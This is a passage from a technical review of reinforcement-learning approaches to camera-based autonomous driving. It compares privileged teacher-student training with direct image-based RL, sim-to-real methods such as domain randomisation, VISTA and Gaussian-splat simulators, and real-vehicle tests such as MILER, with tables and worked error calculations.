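|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full object-level input | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 15.4 | 33.5 |
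| Reduced object-level input | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 12.8 | 27.0 |
| Alberti (images) | 6.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 11.6 |

Alberti left the road slightly less often than the others, but it collided more often and ran red lights about six times as often. Its collision rate was 62% higher than the reduced policy's, and 85% higher per goal reached, because Alberti also made less progress. The two object-level policies had almost the same collision rate per goal, so the reduced policy's lower collision rate may just be because it drove less.

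Yin and colleagues suggest that Alberti runs red lights because a light covers only a few pixels, while the object-level policies receive the light's exact state from far away. Another of their experiments casts some doubt on this explanation. They trained separate policies for 10 billion steps each at resolutions from 32 × 18 to 384 × 216 pixels. The policies reached more goals at higher resolutions, but the safety measures stayed about the same. If small lights were the main problem, red-light violations should have fallen considerably at higher resolutions.

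They also note that Alberti was still improving when training ended, and that they trained it with the object-level policies' settings without adapting those settings to images. More training could therefore reduce its remaining deficit.

### Pictura's results on Waymo layouts

The order reversed when the policies drove, without further training, on road layouts from Waymo's recordings. Each vehicle started where a recorded vehicle had started and had 60 seconds to reach that vehicle's final recorded position. The table shows the percentage of vehicles with each outcome across about 44,000 scenes.

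| Policy | Collision | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full object-level input | 1.5 | 6.7 | 71.8 |
| Reduced object-level input | 2.9 | 14.3 | 58.5 |
| Alberti (images) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

Yin and colleagues reject the explanation that Alberti did better because it had never relied on privileged information. If privileged information had caused the problem, the full object-level policy should have done worse than the reduced one, but it did better on all three measures.

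They credit the form of the input instead. Pictura draws Waymo and CARLA roads in the same colours and shapes, so Alberti's images change little between the two. An object-level policy receives the coordinates and lengths of road segments, which differ between the two sources. CARLA's maps divide roads into segments of at most 10 m, while some Waymo segments are about 100 m long. The policy receives only the midpoint and half the length of each segment, so the edge of the road beside the car can appear as a point tens of metres away. Yin and colleagues therefore divided the Waymo segments into pieces of at most 5 m, the limit that gave the best results.

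The off-road rates support their explanation. Both object-level policies left the road more often in one minute on Waymo layouts than in five minutes on the training maps, which suggests that they handled the new map data poorly. But policies with object-level input do not always transfer this badly. GIGAFLOW's original policy collided in only 0.4% of its Waymax scenarios, although those were much shorter. Yin and colleagues' policies may therefore be weaker than object-level policies can be.

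The layouts in the Waymo test had no traffic lights, so the test also did not cover Alberti's greatest weakness. Each policy shared the road with copies of itself, so a policy that drove erratically also faced more erratic traffic.

Pictura redrew Waymo's recorded scenes as coloured boxes, and Alberti received these drawings instead of the camera images. The result therefore shows that Alberti can handle new streets, but not that it can handle photographs. The drawings also contain no glare, blur or false objects. Alberti's training prepared it for blocked views and distant objects that are hard to make out, but not for the other faults of a real perception system.

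### Behaviour around hidden road users

Yin and colleagues examined the effect of hidden road users more directly. They deleted one nearby road user from a scene and measured how much the policy's probability of braking and the critic's estimated return changed. They did this 88,000 times in 16 scenes and grouped the results by how much of the road user was out of sight.

Alberti's reaction became weaker as less of the road user was visible, and was necessarily zero when nothing was visible, because deleting a fully hidden pedestrian does not change the image. The full object-level policy, however, still reacted to fully hidden road users. It had learned to use information that a real car would not have, so a camera-based student that copied it would be learning from actions with no visible cause.

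A second test compared how the two policies approach blind corners. Yin and colleagues selected recorded moments in which a car neared a corner that hid an oncoming vehicle, then let each policy take over the car from the same position. All other vehicles followed their recordings. Across hundreds of these paired runs, Alberti approached more slowly and was further from the hidden vehicle when it came into view. Both policies slowed down at similar rates after that, so Alberti's extra distance came from its slower approach.

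When the test was repeated at similar corners with no hidden vehicle, Alberti was just as cautious, but the object-level policy accelerated. Much as in the van example, the privileged policy adjusts its speed to what is actually behind the corner, while the camera-based policy allows for what it cannot see.

This is better evidence than the deletion test because Alberti could have learned something other than caution. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a PPO policy trained with hidden pedestrians learned to drive quickly past the obstacle. Alberti's network processes only the current images and has no memory, so its caution must come from the visible layout of the corner.

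The blind-corner test compares speeds, not collisions. It does not show that the object-level policy is dangerous with its usual inputs, since a driver who knows a corner is clear has no need to slow down. The danger arises when a student copies this behaviour without having that information. Yin and colleagues expect such a student to inherit the problem, but they did not train one.

### Recent systems that keep a teacher

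Several other systems from 2026 still use privileged teachers, mainly to reduce computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* trained a teacher on object-level input, using PPO for 25 billion steps. A student then drove every vehicle using Gigapixel's simplified images. At each step, the teacher drove onward in a copy of the current scene, and the student was trained to match the teacher's path.

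In a comparison using a small image network, this method reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning. This count excludes the teacher's 25 billion steps, but those steps took little compute because the teacher had a small network and needed no images.

This result seems to conflict with Pictura because the two projects had different aims. Gigapixel's developers wanted to train a large network of the kind that other camera-based driving systems use, and running and updating such a network billions of times takes a great deal of computation. Alberti's image network has only five convolutional layers, so Pictura shows that direct reinforcement learning is practical for a small network. The computation needed for a large one remains a good reason to use a teacher.

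After this training, Gigapixel's developers adapted the student to real camera images and tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets photorealistically. The student scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. Averaged over all tests, its collisions happened at 2.0 m/s instead of 5.3 m/s. But in the hardest scenarios, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, it scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the network trained on human driving, often because it gave way and got stuck. According to the paper, the student may be unable to work out the teacher's actions from its images when something blocks its view.

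Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, reuse part of the teacher itself. Their method has three steps:

1. A policy with object-level input learns by self-play. This took 96 hours on 16 graphics processors and covered 2.4 billion km.
2. The developers freeze the part of the policy that chooses actions and replace the parts that process roads and other vehicles with an image network.
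3. The image network trains on 1.83 million real camera images, each with a matching list of objects. It learns to produce features that lead to the same actions as the teacher's, which takes another 10 hours on eight processors.

The method therefore needs no recordings of how humans drove. Xiong and colleagues justify it by arguing that the best action depends on the state of the scene, not on how the car perceives it. This holds if the image reveals the state, but when a van blocks the view, two states can produce the same image. Their training penalises the KL divergence from the teacher's action probabilities to the student's. When several states share an image, the student minimises this penalty by averaging the teacher's probabilities. With the van, the student drives on 95% of the time and stops 5% of the time, as in the example.

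Real recordings reduce this problem but do not solve it. If no sensor detected the pedestrian behind the van, the matching object list does not contain the pedestrian either. The teacher then drives on, so the student does not learn to stop at random, but it does not learn to slow down either.

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues at Xiaomi EV, 2026) also trains its student on recorded camera images. Its teacher learned to drive with PPO in simulated scenes based on nuPlan recordings. For each recorded moment, the teacher continues driving from the true state, and the student learns to predict the resulting path from the images. The student never drives in a simulator during training.

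The student proposes 64 paths, and training corrects only the one closest to the teacher's. One proposal can therefore learn to stop at the van while another learns to drive on, which avoids a useless average of the two. A separate network scores the proposals for safety and progress. If the data include the hidden pedestrian, this network can learn that driving on leads to a collision in 5% of cases. But it can only choose among the proposed paths, and the teacher never demonstrates slowing down to look.

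The paper also compares its teacher with human drivers as a source of training paths. Human drivers, like the student, cannot see what is behind a van. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths on real images, a student trained on the teacher's paths scored 93.6, and one trained on human paths scored 93.9. The teacher was the better source only when the developers also used it to generate paths to other destinations, which raised the score to 94.4. A recording of a human driver contains only one path, so it cannot provide these extra paths. The differences are small, and the benchmark has no separate results for hidden pedestrians.

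### What a fair comparison would need

The published scores are not comparable enough to show which design is best. In HUGSIM, *DriveZero* reports a score of 46.6 with additional simulated training scenes and 39.4 without them. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which extends the same group's earlier system, reports the equivalent of 54.8. But TerraTransfer++ was trained on 300,000 HUGSIM images, while DriveZero was trained on none. Xiong, Li and colleagues also changed how two parts of the score are calculated, because their policy chooses one action at a time instead of planning a path. Alberti has no HUGSIM score because it has not learned to process photorealistic images.

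A fair comparison would train the same image network, on the same maps and with the same total computing time, in four ways:

- copying a teacher that receives every road user
- copying a teacher that receives only visible road users and a marking of the areas out of sight
- reinforcement learning on images with a critic that receives the true state
- reinforcement learning on images with a critic that receives only the images

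The computing time would have to include the teacher's training, and each version would need several training runs because results vary by chance. The restricted teacher could learn to slow down at a van without using images, and the reason for the teacher's actions would then be visible to the student. Calculating which road users are out of sight also takes much less computation than drawing four camera views, and Isele and colleagues have already trained policies on this kind of input.

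The test should separate approaches with a hidden pedestrian from otherwise identical approaches without one, and report collisions and travel time for both. With 1,000 approaches of each kind, a student that copies the privileged teacher in the van example would hit about 950 pedestrians and stop unnecessarily about 50 times. A policy that had learned to look would hit few or no pedestrians but lose a little time at every van.

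## Training on realistic or varied images

A driving policy trained by reinforcement learning on rendered images can learn to slow down at a blind corner but fail to do so when shown a photograph of the same corner. This can happen even when the photograph is sharp and shows every road user, because its textures, shadows and colours differ from those in training. Developers reduce this problem by varying the simulator's appearance, translating images between the simulated and real styles, or building the simulator from recordings of real drives.

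### What a policy learns from simulated images

Training encourages a policy to use any image feature that raises its return, whether or not that feature exists outside the simulator. If a simulator draws every road in the same smooth grey, the policy can find the edge of the lane by looking for where the grey ends. On a real road, tree shadows, patches of new asphalt and grass in the cracks break up the surface, so the policy may steer around a shadow.

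In *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained only on CARLA's images could not drive a real car. These networks learned to copy steering commands, so the result is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. But training with rewards does no more than training on steering commands to make a network ignore a texture that never changes.

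### Randomised appearance

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's appearance from episode to episode. Amini and colleagues varied the position of the sun, the weather, and the colour of each type of surface, such as roads, lane markings and buildings. The images look less realistic, but a texture that keeps changing no longer helps predict the right action.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the lane edge from two cues with independent errors. In the simulator, the shape of the edge gives a standard error of 0.2 m and the road's texture gives 0.1 m. The most accurate combination gives the texture 80% of the weight, so if a real road's texture shifts that cue by 1 m, the combined estimate is wrong by 0.8 m. Suppose the developers instead vary the textures so widely that the texture cue has a standard error of 1 m in training. Its best weight falls to about 4%, and the same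 shift causes an error of only 4 cm, even if the simulator never contained the real road's texture.

Randomisation raises the combined standard error from 0.09 m to 0.19 m on the original simulated road, where texture was a useful cue. It can also destroy useful information, since a policy cannot learn what a red light means if the lights change colour at random. It has no effect on anything the developers leave constant, such as the shape of the pedestrians.

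Amini and colleagues put a network trained this way in a real car and tested it on rural roads at 20 km/h. The safety driver had to intervene every 220 m on average, which is far from usable but better than a network that could not drive there at all. This network, too, learned from CARLA's steering commands rather than from reward.

### Translating between simulated and real images

Image translation is meant to make simulated and real images look alike. Pan, You, Wang and Lu used it in *Virtual to Real Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2017) to train a reinforcement learning policy on simulated images that a network had made more realistic.

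A common method of image translation needs no matching pairs of simulated and real images. One network, F, turns simulated images into realistic ones, and another, G, does the reverse. A third network learns to distinguish F's output from real photographs, while F learns to produce images that the third network classifies as real. Training also penalises the difference between a simulated image x and its reconstruction, G(F(x)), which makes F less likely to change the content of the scene.

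*Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, by Bewley and colleagues (2018), instead converts simulated and real images to a shared internal code. A driving network learns by imitation to predict the simulator's steering commands from this code, so it can process real images without any real steering data. On the same rural roads, Amini and colleagues' own network of this type needed an intervention every 700 m, about a third as often as the network trained with random appearances. They attribute the difference to the real images used in its training.

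According to Amini and colleagues, translation can transfer textures and sensor noise, but not the way real drivers and pedestrians behave. It can also change what is in the scene, because the round-trip penalty discourages such changes but doesn't prevent them. In reinforcement learning, this would give the policy misleading rewards. If F erases a pedestrian, the simulator still penalises the policy for hitting someone it can't see. If F adds a parked car, the policy can drive through it without a penalty, and may learn that some things that look like cars are harmless.

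### VISTA

Amini and colleagues avoided simulated textures altogether. Their simulator, VISTA, creates each image from a real recording in four steps:

1. It finds the recorded frame closest to the virtual car's position.
2. A network estimates how far away each pixel of that frame is.
3. The computer places the pixels in three dimensions and calculates where each would appear from the virtual car's viewpoint.
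4. It crops the result to a narrower view than the camera's original 120° and fills any gaps from neighbouring pixels.

The policy controls only the steering. It receives a reward of 1 for every step until the car is more than 1 m from the recorded path, which ends the episode. It never receives the human driver's steering commands. After about 1.5 million training iterations, it could typically drive 10 km in the simulator without leaving its lane.

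VISTA can move the viewpoint by up to 1.5 m and turn it by up to 15°. Larger moves expose errors in the estimated distances. If the viewpoint moves sideways by x, a point at distance Z shifts by fx/Z pixels in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and a sideways move of 1 m, a point 10 m away should shift by 100 pixels. If the network estimates 12 m, the point shifts by only 83 pixels, 17 too few. The same 20% error at 40 m misplaces a point by only 4 pixels, so the misplacement is largest for nearby objects. Moving the viewpoint can also leave gaps in the image. If the edge of a parked van is 10 m away and the wall behind it is 20 m away, the edge shifts by 100 pixels and the wall by 50, which can leave a strip 50 pixels wide that the recorded frame does not show.

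The policy drove a full-size Toyota Prius for more than 10 km on roads that were not in its training data, and the safety driver never had to intervene. With 95% confidence, this puts the true average distance between interventions above about 3.3 km. The researchers also started the car badly off-centre or pointing the wrong way. The policy returned to the middle of the lane more than twice as often as the next best network, which had learned to imitate human driving on real images.

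This is strong evidence that a reinforcement-learned policy can move from a simulator to real camera images without further training. However, the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from realistic images, because the VISTA policy was also the only one trained by reinforcement learning. The task was lane keeping at 20 km/h, and VISTA did not yet simulate other moving road users. A later version, *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021), adds lidar and event cameras, which register changes in brightness, and its policies also drove a full-size car without modification.

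### Scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting

Newer simulators combine all the frames of a recording into one three-dimensional scene. In 3D Gaussian splatting, the scene consists of a large number of soft-edged, coloured blobs, each with a position, shape and opacity. The computer projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

C = Σᵢ cᵢαᵢ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

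where cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. A blob with an opacity of 0.7 in front of a solid wall therefore contributes 70% of the pixel's colour, and the wall contributes 30%. The software adjusts all the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

At each step of training, the simulator moves the car and its cameras according to the chosen action, then renders a new image from each camera, as *ParkingWorld* (2026) describes for a parking policy. Because the scene draws on many frames, one frame can fill in what a parked van hid in another.

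The images still get worse away from the recorded path, because many different arrangements of blobs look correct from that path. Suppose a blob on the side of a parked car is placed 11 m away when it should be 10 m away. The software can adjust the blob's size and colour so that it looks right in the recorded frames. With the camera above, moving 2 m sideways puts the blob 18 pixels out of place. If its neighbours have different errors, the car's surface tears. *CARLA-GS* (2026) reports such tearing, especially for nearby vehicles recorded from too few angles.

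One remedy, introduced in *ReconDreamer* (2024), is to repair the images with another network. As *ReconDreamer#* (2026) describes it, a partly trained reconstruction renders blurred images along the recorded path, and the repair network learns to turn them into the matching real frames. The network then repairs images rendered from new paths, and these become additional training data for the reconstruction. The repaired images look better, but where no camera recorded the scene, the network can only fill in plausible content.

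### How a policy could exploit rendering faults

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that increases reward, even if it works only because of a fault in the training images. Suppose a policy loses reward for leaving the recorded path, and the images become blurrier the further it strays. The policy can then stay on the path by steering towards whatever keeps the image sharp. On a real car, the image is equally sharp everywhere in the lane, so this cue disappears. Similarly, if rendered vehicles have faint halos, the policy may learn to brake for halos and miss real vehicles, which have none.

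This remains a risk rather than an established failure. Developers could measure it by giving the policy a recorded frame and the simulator's version of the same frame, then comparing its actions. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) uses a closed-loop variant of this test. It runs the same policies with two image generators while keeping the traffic and physics fixed, so any systematic difference in driving comes from the images. This can show that a policy is sensitive to the generator, but it may miss a fault that both generators share.

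### Collision rates in RAD

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, describe their system as the first to train a camera-based driving policy by reinforcement learning in scenes of this kind. The policy first learned from 2,000 hours of human driving. The researchers then rebuilt 4,305 recordings of dense, risky traffic, using 3,968 for reinforcement learning and 337 for testing.

The policy chooses its steering and speed for the next half second, and PPO penalises collisions and large deviations from the human driver's path or heading. Each of these events also ends the episode, because the images usually become too noisy afterwards. Between rounds of PPO, the policy continues to imitate human driving on real images. This probably also limits its reliance on rendering faults, since cues found only in rendered images do not help it imitate driving on real ones.

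| Training after the initial imitation | Collision ratio | Deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.066 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.143 | 0.080 |
| Four reinforcement steps per imitation step | 0.089 | 0.063 |
| Eight reinforcement steps per imitation step | 0.125 | 0.084 |

If each ratio is a share of the 337 test scenes, imitation alone led to collisions in 77 scenes and the best mixture in 30. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it did not come from ending more drives early, since the deviation ratio hardly changed. The gap between the last two rows is less certain. Gao and colleagues also apparently selected the best mixture on the same scenes they used for the final comparison, which makes its result look slightly too good.

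Gao and colleagues achieved the reduction by combining PPO with a second training signal that uses the direction of each danger. After a collision with a vehicle ahead, for example, the signal shifts probability directly from accelerating to braking. The collision ratio was 0.249 without this signal, no better than imitation, and 0.187 without PPO.

These figures come from rebuilt scenes, so they do not show how often the policy would collide on a real road. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so one following closely will hit the policy's car if the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their images are weakest for pedestrians, views the cameras did not record, and low light.

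### AlpaSim and AlpaGym

NVIDIA's AlpaSim is an openly available simulator that uses similar reconstructions. It renders new camera images at every step but checks for collisions and road departures on separate geometry (*OpenLongTail*, 2026). A badly rendered vehicle therefore still counts as an obstacle, even if the policy cannot recognise it.

AlpaGym connects AlpaSim to reinforcement learning. In an NVIDIA example, the reward increases with progress and falls by 10 for a collision, by 5 for leaving the road, and slightly with distance from the recorded path. The example shows how to run the software but does not measure whether the trained policy collides less.

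In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used PPO in AlpaSim to improve a policy trained by imitation. They penalised the policy when the car was between 1 m and 4 m to the side of the recorded path. This keeps the car where the images are best but gives the policy less practice at swerving around an obstacle or recovering from a large error. They trained only about 0.5 million additional parameters and left the original 48.3 million unchanged, which limits how far the policy can adapt to the simulator's faults.

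Photorealistic rendering slowed this training. The policy made about 940,000 decisions in 34.5 hours on eight H100 processors, or about eight per second. Pictura, which draws coloured boxes, trained at up to 1.3 million agent-steps per second on 32 H100s. Part of the difference comes from the photorealistic policy's larger network, but the gap in speed helps explain why developers mostly use rebuilt scenes to improve a policy that can already drive.

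Lim and colleagues do not report collision rates before and after reinforcement learning. They acknowledge a perception problem that remains after this training. Their software discards planned paths that would hit a detected object, so a path towards an undetected object can pass the check.

In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced the rate of leaving the road in AlpaSim from 24.0% to 12.0%. The training seems to have optimised the NAVSIM benchmark's scoring, with AlpaSim used only for testing. If so, the policy had no opportunity to learn AlpaSim's rendering faults, which makes the improvement more convincing.

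### New weather and new towns

Developers can test part of this problem without a real car by changing the simulated town or weather after training. In *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, the developers trained one policy by reinforcement learning and another by imitation. Both learned in one town and in four types of weather, including rain and clear sunset. The tests added a second town and two new types of weather. The developers repeated the tests for CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018), with these results:

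| Test conditions | Reinforcement learning, straight road | Reinforcement learning, full route with traffic | Imitation, full route with traffic | Reinforcement learning, km per collision with a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 88% | 7% | 82% | 0.24 |
| New weather | 74% | 4% | 78% | 0.28 |
| New town | 79% | 5% | 53% | 0.12 |
| New town and weather | 80% | 6% | 47% | 0.12 |

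The success rates with traffic are a poor measure of robustness, because a success rate of 7% cannot fall much further. The distance between collisions is more informative, and it halved in the new town but did not fall in new weather. The success rates on straight roads understate the decline in the new town, because routes there were about 100 m long, compared with about 200 m in the first town. A policy that completes 88% of 200 m routes should complete about 94% of 100 m routes if it is equally reliable per metre, but this one completed only 79%.

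The developers explain that training covered several types of weather but only one town, and that the second town had different textures and buildings. They also added blur, noise and brightness changes to the imitation policy's training images, but not to those of the reinforcement-learned policy. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the reinforcement-learned policy used an older algorithm with little tuning and drove badly everywhere.

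Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a soft actor-critic policy in CARLA's Town10HD at night, in heavy rain and fog. To adapt it to Town02, they trained it so that its action probabilities, attention to road users and uncertainty would be similar in both towns. The adapted policy succeeded in 85.0% of drives in Town02, compared with 72.1% and 80.3% for two versions without the full method. It succeeded in every drive in Town05 without any adaptation to that town.

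These figures are hard to interpret. The policy succeeded in 91.2% of drives in its training town, so its perfect result in Town05 suggests that the test there was easier. The training town's results also show no collisions, departures from the road or timeouts per kilometre, which leaves the 8.8% of drives that failed unexplained. In Town02 the driving score reaches 214, although CARLA's standard score cannot exceed 100.

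It is also unclear how much the experiment tests image perception. The policy bases its decisions on the relative positions, speeds and types of nearby road users, with an uncertainty for each. Fog and darkness make the task much harder if a detector estimates these values from camera images, but have little effect on the input if the simulator supplies them.

### Dirty lenses, failed cameras and rare weather

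A simulator contains a camera fault only if developers add it or if it occurred in the recordings. Some of VISTA's recordings had raindrops on the lens, and policies learned almost as quickly from these as from dry recordings. This doesn't show how well a policy trained in dry weather drives in rain. When the virtual car moves sideways, VISTA also shifts the drops in the image as if they were on the road, whereas real drops stay in the same place on the lens.

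A small patch of dirt that stays in one place can hide a pedestrian until the car is too close to stop. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s while a pedestrian walks towards its path at 1.4 m/s, and both will reach the same point at the same time. From the car, the pedestrian stays about 8° from straight ahead. A vertical streak of dirt 5° wide at that angle would completely hide a pedestrian 0.5 m wide until they were less than 6 m away. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs over 8 m to stop. Training with random spots that move from frame to frame would not prepare a policy for this, because the pedestrian would keep reappearing.

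A failed camera can also be hard to detect. Sensor dropout prepares a policy for a black image, but a camera may instead repeat its last good frame. A policy without memory, such as the one trained in VISTA, cannot detect a frozen image because each frame looks normal by itself. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 m for every second the image is out of date.

A camera-corruption test should include persistent faults and run in closed loop so their effects can build up. Developers could drive the same routes with a clean camera, a fixed streak, a frozen image and a blurred lens, increasing the severity step by step. They would need to report route completion along with collisions.

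Rare weather is hard to add to streets rebuilt from recordings, because each rebuilt street reproduces the light and weather of the day it was recorded. A policy trained on a collection with no snow therefore gets no practice in snow. The CARLA simulator can vary rain, fog and the position of the sun on any street, but its images have artificial textures that rebuilt scenes avoid. Developers could add snow to a rebuilt street with generated images, but they would then need real recordings of snow to check that the result looks right.

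## Tests on real vehicles

On a real vehicle, errors in the sensors, perception software, steering and brakes occur together, including errors that no developer thought to simulate. This makes a successful test convincing but a failure hard to explain. A car that swerves may have received a wrong map or steered too late. A safety driver usually takes over before a collision, so researchers mostly count interventions.

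### Early tests

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve trained a lane-following policy from camera images on a full-size car, using the car's own computers. Talpaert, Sobh and colleagues report in *Exploring applications of deep reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving systems* (2019) that the policy completed a trial on a 250 m section of road, and that the system first trained in simulation. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues describe it in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) as training without simulation. Both accounts can be right if the Wayve team used simulation only to choose the training settings.

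A policy that trains on the car learns from the same kind of images it will use later, including their real noise. But the car can only collect data in real time, and the policy only experiences the disturbances that occur on that road. At ten decisions per second, the billion training steps of the MILER policy described below would take more than three years of non-stop driving.

*Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2019) instead trained policies in CARLA and compared several versions on a full-size car. Each policy received an image from a single camera and a segmentation of that image, which labelled every pixel as road, vehicle and so on. The segmentation network had also trained on labelled real images, which made the policy's input more similar in the simulator and on the road. As Steinecker and colleagues point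 out, the car drove at a constant speed and the policy only steered. The VISTA policy also only steered in its test on a real car. Because the policies didn't control speed, neither test could show whether they would slow down when their view was poor.

### Following a virtual car

A policy can fail on a real car even if its perception is perfect. Suppose that the real steering responds 0.2 s later than the simulated steering. The policy turns the wheel, observes no effect, turns it further and then has to correct in the other direction. Sisask and colleagues prepared their policy for such differences by varying the steering and acceleration response during training. Steinecker and colleagues keep the differences away from the policy altogether, by having it control a virtual car:

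1. At the start, the computer places a virtual car where the real one is, with the same speed and heading.
2. The policy controls the virtual car, which moves exactly as it did in the training simulator.
3. Conventional controllers make the real car follow the virtual one.
4. If the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for one time step. If the real car gets ahead, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

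The virtual car follows a bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel that never slip sideways. The real car's steering corrects its sideways distance from the virtual car's path and any difference in heading. Its acceleration is

a_real = a_virtual + 1.5 · (s_virtual − s_real) + 1.0 · (v_virtual − v_real)

where s is the distance along the path and v the speed. The virtual car's position and speed in this formula are those of one time step earlier, so the real car follows about 0.1 s behind. If it is 20 cm too far back and 0.3 m/s too slow, it accelerates by an extra 0.6 m/s².

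Steinecker and colleagues tested the method on a 1.9 km route in a closed, paved area, at up to about 40 km/h. The real car deviated sideways from the virtual car's path by 2.9 cm on average and 18.5 cm at most. Its position along the path was off by 6.8 cm on average and by 50 cm at most, just after the start. They expect the method to need a better vehicle model for manoeuvres such as drifting, where the tyres slip.

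The car followed a previously recorded path using precise satellite positioning, so the test did not evaluate perception. It did show that the difference between simulated and real vehicle dynamics can be as small as a few centimetres. A large error in later tests with the same method is therefore more likely to come from perception.

### MILER's clean training maps

In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) added perception to this method. Their policy receives a bird's-eye-view map of the 60 m × 60 m area around the car, divided into 25 cm cells. Each cell is marked as drivable (such as a paved road), semi-drivable (grass), non-drivable (an obstacle) or unknown. The policy also receives the car's own state, a target speed and a rough route that may lead through obstacles.

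In training, the maps come from a simulator without textures or cameras that generates random landscapes of these classes. The policy trained with PPO for a billion steps on 3,800 such landscapes, which took 68 hours on a single graphics processor. On the real car, a network called BEVFusion turns camera images and lidar points into the same kind of map, so the policy can drive the car without further training.

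A map also works well with the virtual car. The sensors are on the real car, but the policy needs the virtual car's surroundings as input. Software can shift and rotate a map by the difference between the two cars' positions, whereas it would have to re-render a camera image.

Steinecker and colleagues randomised the car's position, heading, speed and steering at the start of each training drive, but they describe no errors in the maps themselves. In training, obstacles did not appear, disappear or change shape from one frame to the next. The policy bases each decision on a single map and has no memory of earlier ones. They chose this design to avoid inconsistencies over time between the simulator and the real car.

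Two other design choices probably made the policy less sensitive to map errors. Training penalised high speeds within about 4 m of an obstacle, so the car usually drives slowly where a misplaced edge would matter most. The policy also controls how quickly the acceleration and steering rate change, instead of setting them directly. If it makes ten decisions per second, a single wrong map can change the acceleration by only about 0.2 m/s². This protects against errors that last one frame but not persistent ones.

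The policy also learned not to drive too fast for the range of its map. In training, it stayed below 40 km/h even when the target speed was higher. Under the car's braking limits, stopping takes 21.4 m from 30 km/h and 28.4 m from 35 km/h. From 40 km/h it would take about 36 m, but the map extends only 30 m ahead. Because the training maps had the same limited range as the real ones, driving faster would have led to collisions with obstacles that appeared too late for the car to stop. A policy that received the whole landscape would not have had this reason to slow down.

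### MILER on the test track

Steinecker and colleagues tested the same trained network on two vehicles, using a 3.0 km track with trees, containers, poles, construction barriers, hairpin bends, gravel and tall grass. The 1.8-tonne vehicle drove in dry daylight, and the 2.5-tonne vehicle drove in the evening in rain. Each attempted three laps. Together they drove 17.3 km without human intervention, averaging about 15 km/h and reaching a maximum of 33.6 km/h.

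The first vehicle completed all its laps. On its third lap, the second vehicle stopped at a narrow gap that it had driven through on the previous lap. This time, the perception network marked so much of the gap as non-drivable that the remaining space was too narrow for the car. Steinecker and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rain and the fading light.

Stopping was the correct decision given that map. The perception error persisted, so a policy that averaged successive maps would probably have stopped too. A policy that remembered the previous lap could have treated the new obstacle as doubtful, but driving on would have been risky. The error was less dangerous than missing a real container, which could cause a crash, because a false obstacle on an empty track only causes a delay.

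Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much perception affects driving. Both vehicles drove a simpler 1.8 km route without obstacles, first using their own perceived maps and then using identical maps drawn from a precise digital map of the road. With their own maps, their speeds differed by 0.32 m/s on average and their paths by 12 cm, compared with 0.15 m/s and 8 cm with identical maps. Differences in perception therefore roughly doubled the difference in speed. This comparison does not reveal errors that both vehicles shared.

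Steinecker and colleagues also tested the second vehicle without the virtual car, sending the policy's commands directly to the steering and drive. The vehicle failed to take the first bend and stopped in front of an obstacle. The virtual car was therefore essential to the result, but the experiment does not show how much the policy contributed to robustness against perception errors. Measuring that would require testing a second policy on the same track, for example one trained on corrupted maps. The tests also included no moving traffic, which they leave to future work.

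### How much 17.3 km can show

If failures occur at a constant average rate of r per kilometre, the probability of driving 17.3 km without one is e^(−17.3r), which falls to 5% when r is 0.173. A test of this length without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the policy fails less often than about once every 5.8 km.

This calculation counts the stop at the narrow gap as a success because nobody had to intervene. If the stop counts as a failure, the limit becomes about one failure every 3.6 km. Both figures treat every kilometre as new, although the vehicles passed the same obstacles on every lap. The test is therefore weaker evidence about performance on an unfamiliar road than its length suggests.

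Researchers would need about 2.5 million km of crash-free driving to show, with the same confidence, that a policy crashes less often than the human average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. At MILER's average speed, that would take more than 18 years of non-stop driving. No research group can do this with two cars, so real-vehicle tests are more useful for finding out how a policy fails than for proving that it is safe.

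### Turning one camera image into a map

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, also used a map to transfer a policy from a simulator, but they created it from a single front camera. A standard segmentation network first labels each pixel. The software then assumes that the ground is flat and calculates where on the ground each pixel lies. For a camera at height h, a point that appears at an angle θ below the horizon is at a distance of

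d = h / tan θ

This needs no training data, but it is sensitive to the angle of the camera. When the van brakes for an obstacle, its nose can dip, which makes the obstacle appear farther away than it is. With the camera 1.7 m above the ground, as on their test van, a dip of half a degree makes a point 5 m away appear 15 cm too far away, and a point 10 m away almost 60 cm too far.

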